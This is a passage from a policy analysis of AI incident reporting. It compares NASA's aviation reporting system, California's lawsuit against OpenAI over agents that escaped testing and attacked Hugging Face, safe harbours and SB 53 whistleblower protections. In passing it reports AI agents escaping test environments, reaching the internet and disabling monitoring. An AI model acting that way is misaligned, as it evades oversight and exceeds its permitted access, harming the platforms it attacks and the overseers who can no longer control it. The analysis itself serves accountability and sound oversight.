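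The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots, and has received more than two million in total. Analysts read each report, contact the reporter if they need more detail, then remove anything that could identify the person. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

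Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension when all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

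Even then, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record. The pilot escapes the punishment but not the finding.

An independent recipient for reports would suit frontier AI well, and so would waiving the penalty while keeping the finding. Anonymity is much harder because there are so few developers. If an official removed OpenAI's name from an account of 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models, everyone in the industry would still know whose agents they were. Removing names would protect individual engineers better, though colleagues might guess who wrote a report about a test that only six people worked on.

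Immunity also matters less to an AI engineer, who has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. NASA's reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report it. An AI scheme would have the same limitation unless inspectors also searched the logs.

Developers may also under-report because admitting that their agents are hard to control could lose them customers to less candid competitors. Airlines face less of this pressure because they compete more on fares and routes than on safety. The authority could reduce the risk by sending each lesson to every developer at once and by not publicly ranking developers by incident count.

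### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The conflict between candour and liability has arisen in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach.

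On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains three main allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- **Unsafe testing.** OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".
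- **Misleading claims.** OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies.
- **Obstruction.** OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

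OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri described "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Pusateri also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

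OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts cover the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. But they may not, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish under its own criteria, and some of the 80 may have been brief escapes that affected nobody. A legal definition of an incident, with a duty to report every one, would have made the two counts comparable. By 30 September, the company had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, so some victims may know about incidents that the public doesn't.

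The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would together pay up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe up to $5 billion. California courts have some freedom in how they count. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, they counted individual communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is seeking a court order to change how the company operates, which may matter more than the money.

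A lawyer at another AI company could draw the unfortunate lesson from this that the cautious course is to publish less and write less down. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both publications were useful, and OpenAI could have kept them to itself. The number 80 also comes from OpenAI.

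But this lesson is only partly right. Much of the case is about OpenAI being too secretive, as Johnson (2026) emphasises in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, and a company can't defend itself against that by disclosing less. Bonta could also try to prove the allegation of unsafe testing without OpenAI's blog posts, using logs, internal policies and engineers' testimony. Relying on that evidence wherever possible would let the state punish bad testing without discouraging other companies from reporting honestly.

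### What a safe harbour should cover

A **safe harbour** is a legal promise that anyone who meets certain conditions will not face a particular consequence. GovAI's September brief recommends that policymakers try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. Emergent reports that the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. The task force can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing, so its proposal would remove only some of the legal risk.

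A safe harbour could protect a company from three consequences of reporting.

| Consequence | What the safe harbour would cover | What it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Honest mistakes in a prompt report, and reasonable judgements about borderline events | Reports that are false, knowingly incomplete or late; failure to repair a known fault |
| Use in court | The report itself, and drafts written only to prepare it | Logs, emails, internal policies and what engineers remember |
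| Disclosure | The company's name and technical secrets, when the authority shares lessons | Warnings to victims and to agencies that have to act |

The federal cyber incident act of 2022 is a precedent for the second row. It bars anyone from using a company's mandatory report as evidence against the company in court, or from obtaining the report from the company for a lawsuit. The same protection covers documents the company created solely to prepare the report. Its other records remain available, so a company can't shield a damaging email by attaching it to the report.

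Critics object that safe harbours shield negligence, and some proposals deserve the criticism. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for mass-casualty events. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Another critic, quoted by PPC Land, argued that the bill would leave liability "reduced to compliance rituals". If a company could escape the $50 million in the earlier example by filing a form, it would report every incident but have much less reason to prevent the next one.

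The protections in the table are much narrower. A victim can still sue for the full damage and use the logs to prove the case. But victims are still at some disadvantage, because a lawyer who has not seen the report may not know which logs to ask for. This is a good reason to combine any safe harbour with a duty to give victims the technical facts directly.

Protection should also not extend to deliberate or reckless acts, or to a company that destroyed evidence. Aviation's five-year rule suggests that a company should also lose protection if the same fault recurs after it promised a repair. Protection should require companies to meet the legal deadline, rather than to report before anyone else notices. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's confession was still valuable.

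Such a safe harbour would have changed little about California's lawsuit. It would not cover OpenAI's public statements or its testing practices, and OpenAI would still have to answer the subpoenas. It would mainly help companies deciding whether to report an incident that no outsider has noticed. Nobody knows how often those companies would use it, so a trial period of two or three years makes sense. Inspectors could search samples of logs for incidents before and during the trial period, and legislators could let the protection lapse if the share of incidents that companies report did not rise.

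### Employees who report

A company can't always keep an incident secret, because employees who know about it may tell the authorities. Suppose 20 employees know about the incident in the earlier example, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Together with the 10% chance that outsiders find out, this raises the chance of discovery to about 40%. Silence now costs the company about $28 million on average, more than the $20 million cost of reporting. Protecting employees who report can therefore lead companies to report incidents without higher fines, and without sending the authority many trivial reports.

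SB 53 builds on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains which protections SB 53 adds and for whom.

| Person | Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Reporting a danger from a catastrophic risk, with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
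| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

The middle column covers a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident, a developer's false statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the disclosures every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

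These are real gains, but the protection for reporting violations is limited by California's narrow definition of an incident. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the state in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI did not have to report this to California, and the engineer could not complain that it had failed to. The engineer could have argued that the company was breaking its own framework, or that an agent's intrusion into someone else's system broke a computer crime law. Either argument might have succeeded, but an engineer shouldn't need to be right about a difficult legal question to avoid being fired.

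It is unclear which employees qualify for the wider protection, which covers dangers that involve no violation, since "addressing" the risk could describe a small safety team or everyone who works on information security. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and few engineers could confidently estimate whether a problem reaches that threshold. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and can protect someone who warns of significant harm to a single person. California's protection covers warnings to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but oddly not to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

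LawAI also found that using the internal channel could expose employees to retaliation. They may use it if they act in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Someone who reports an honest but weakly supported worry could be unprotected if the company identified them. The state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, although a lawsuit by the employee might.

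Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue more basically that the law puts the burden of reporting dangers on individuals who may lose their careers, when the companies should carry it. They also note that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so non-disclosure agreements can silence these evaluators, who have the fewest conflicts of interest. In a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. This is worrying, but the evidence is thin, since the article does not give the number of respondents. California has since hired specialists, which may help.

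Ganz and Koch are right that companies should have the main duty to report. But reports from employees would be useful even under a perfect reporting law, because employees are often the only people who can reveal that a company has broken it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Duball reports that the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They had allegedly shared confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of the three confirmed having been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face breach.

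Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. A company can have good reasons to control information even after inviting investigators in, but dismissing the person who deals with those investigators may discourage other employees from talking to them.

SB 53 might not protect an employee who shares information with METR, because METR is a private evaluator, not an authority or a manager. California could close this gap by letting employees speak freely to any evaluator the developer has engaged to investigate an incident. The developer and evaluator would agree written limits on sharing technical secrets before the work starts.
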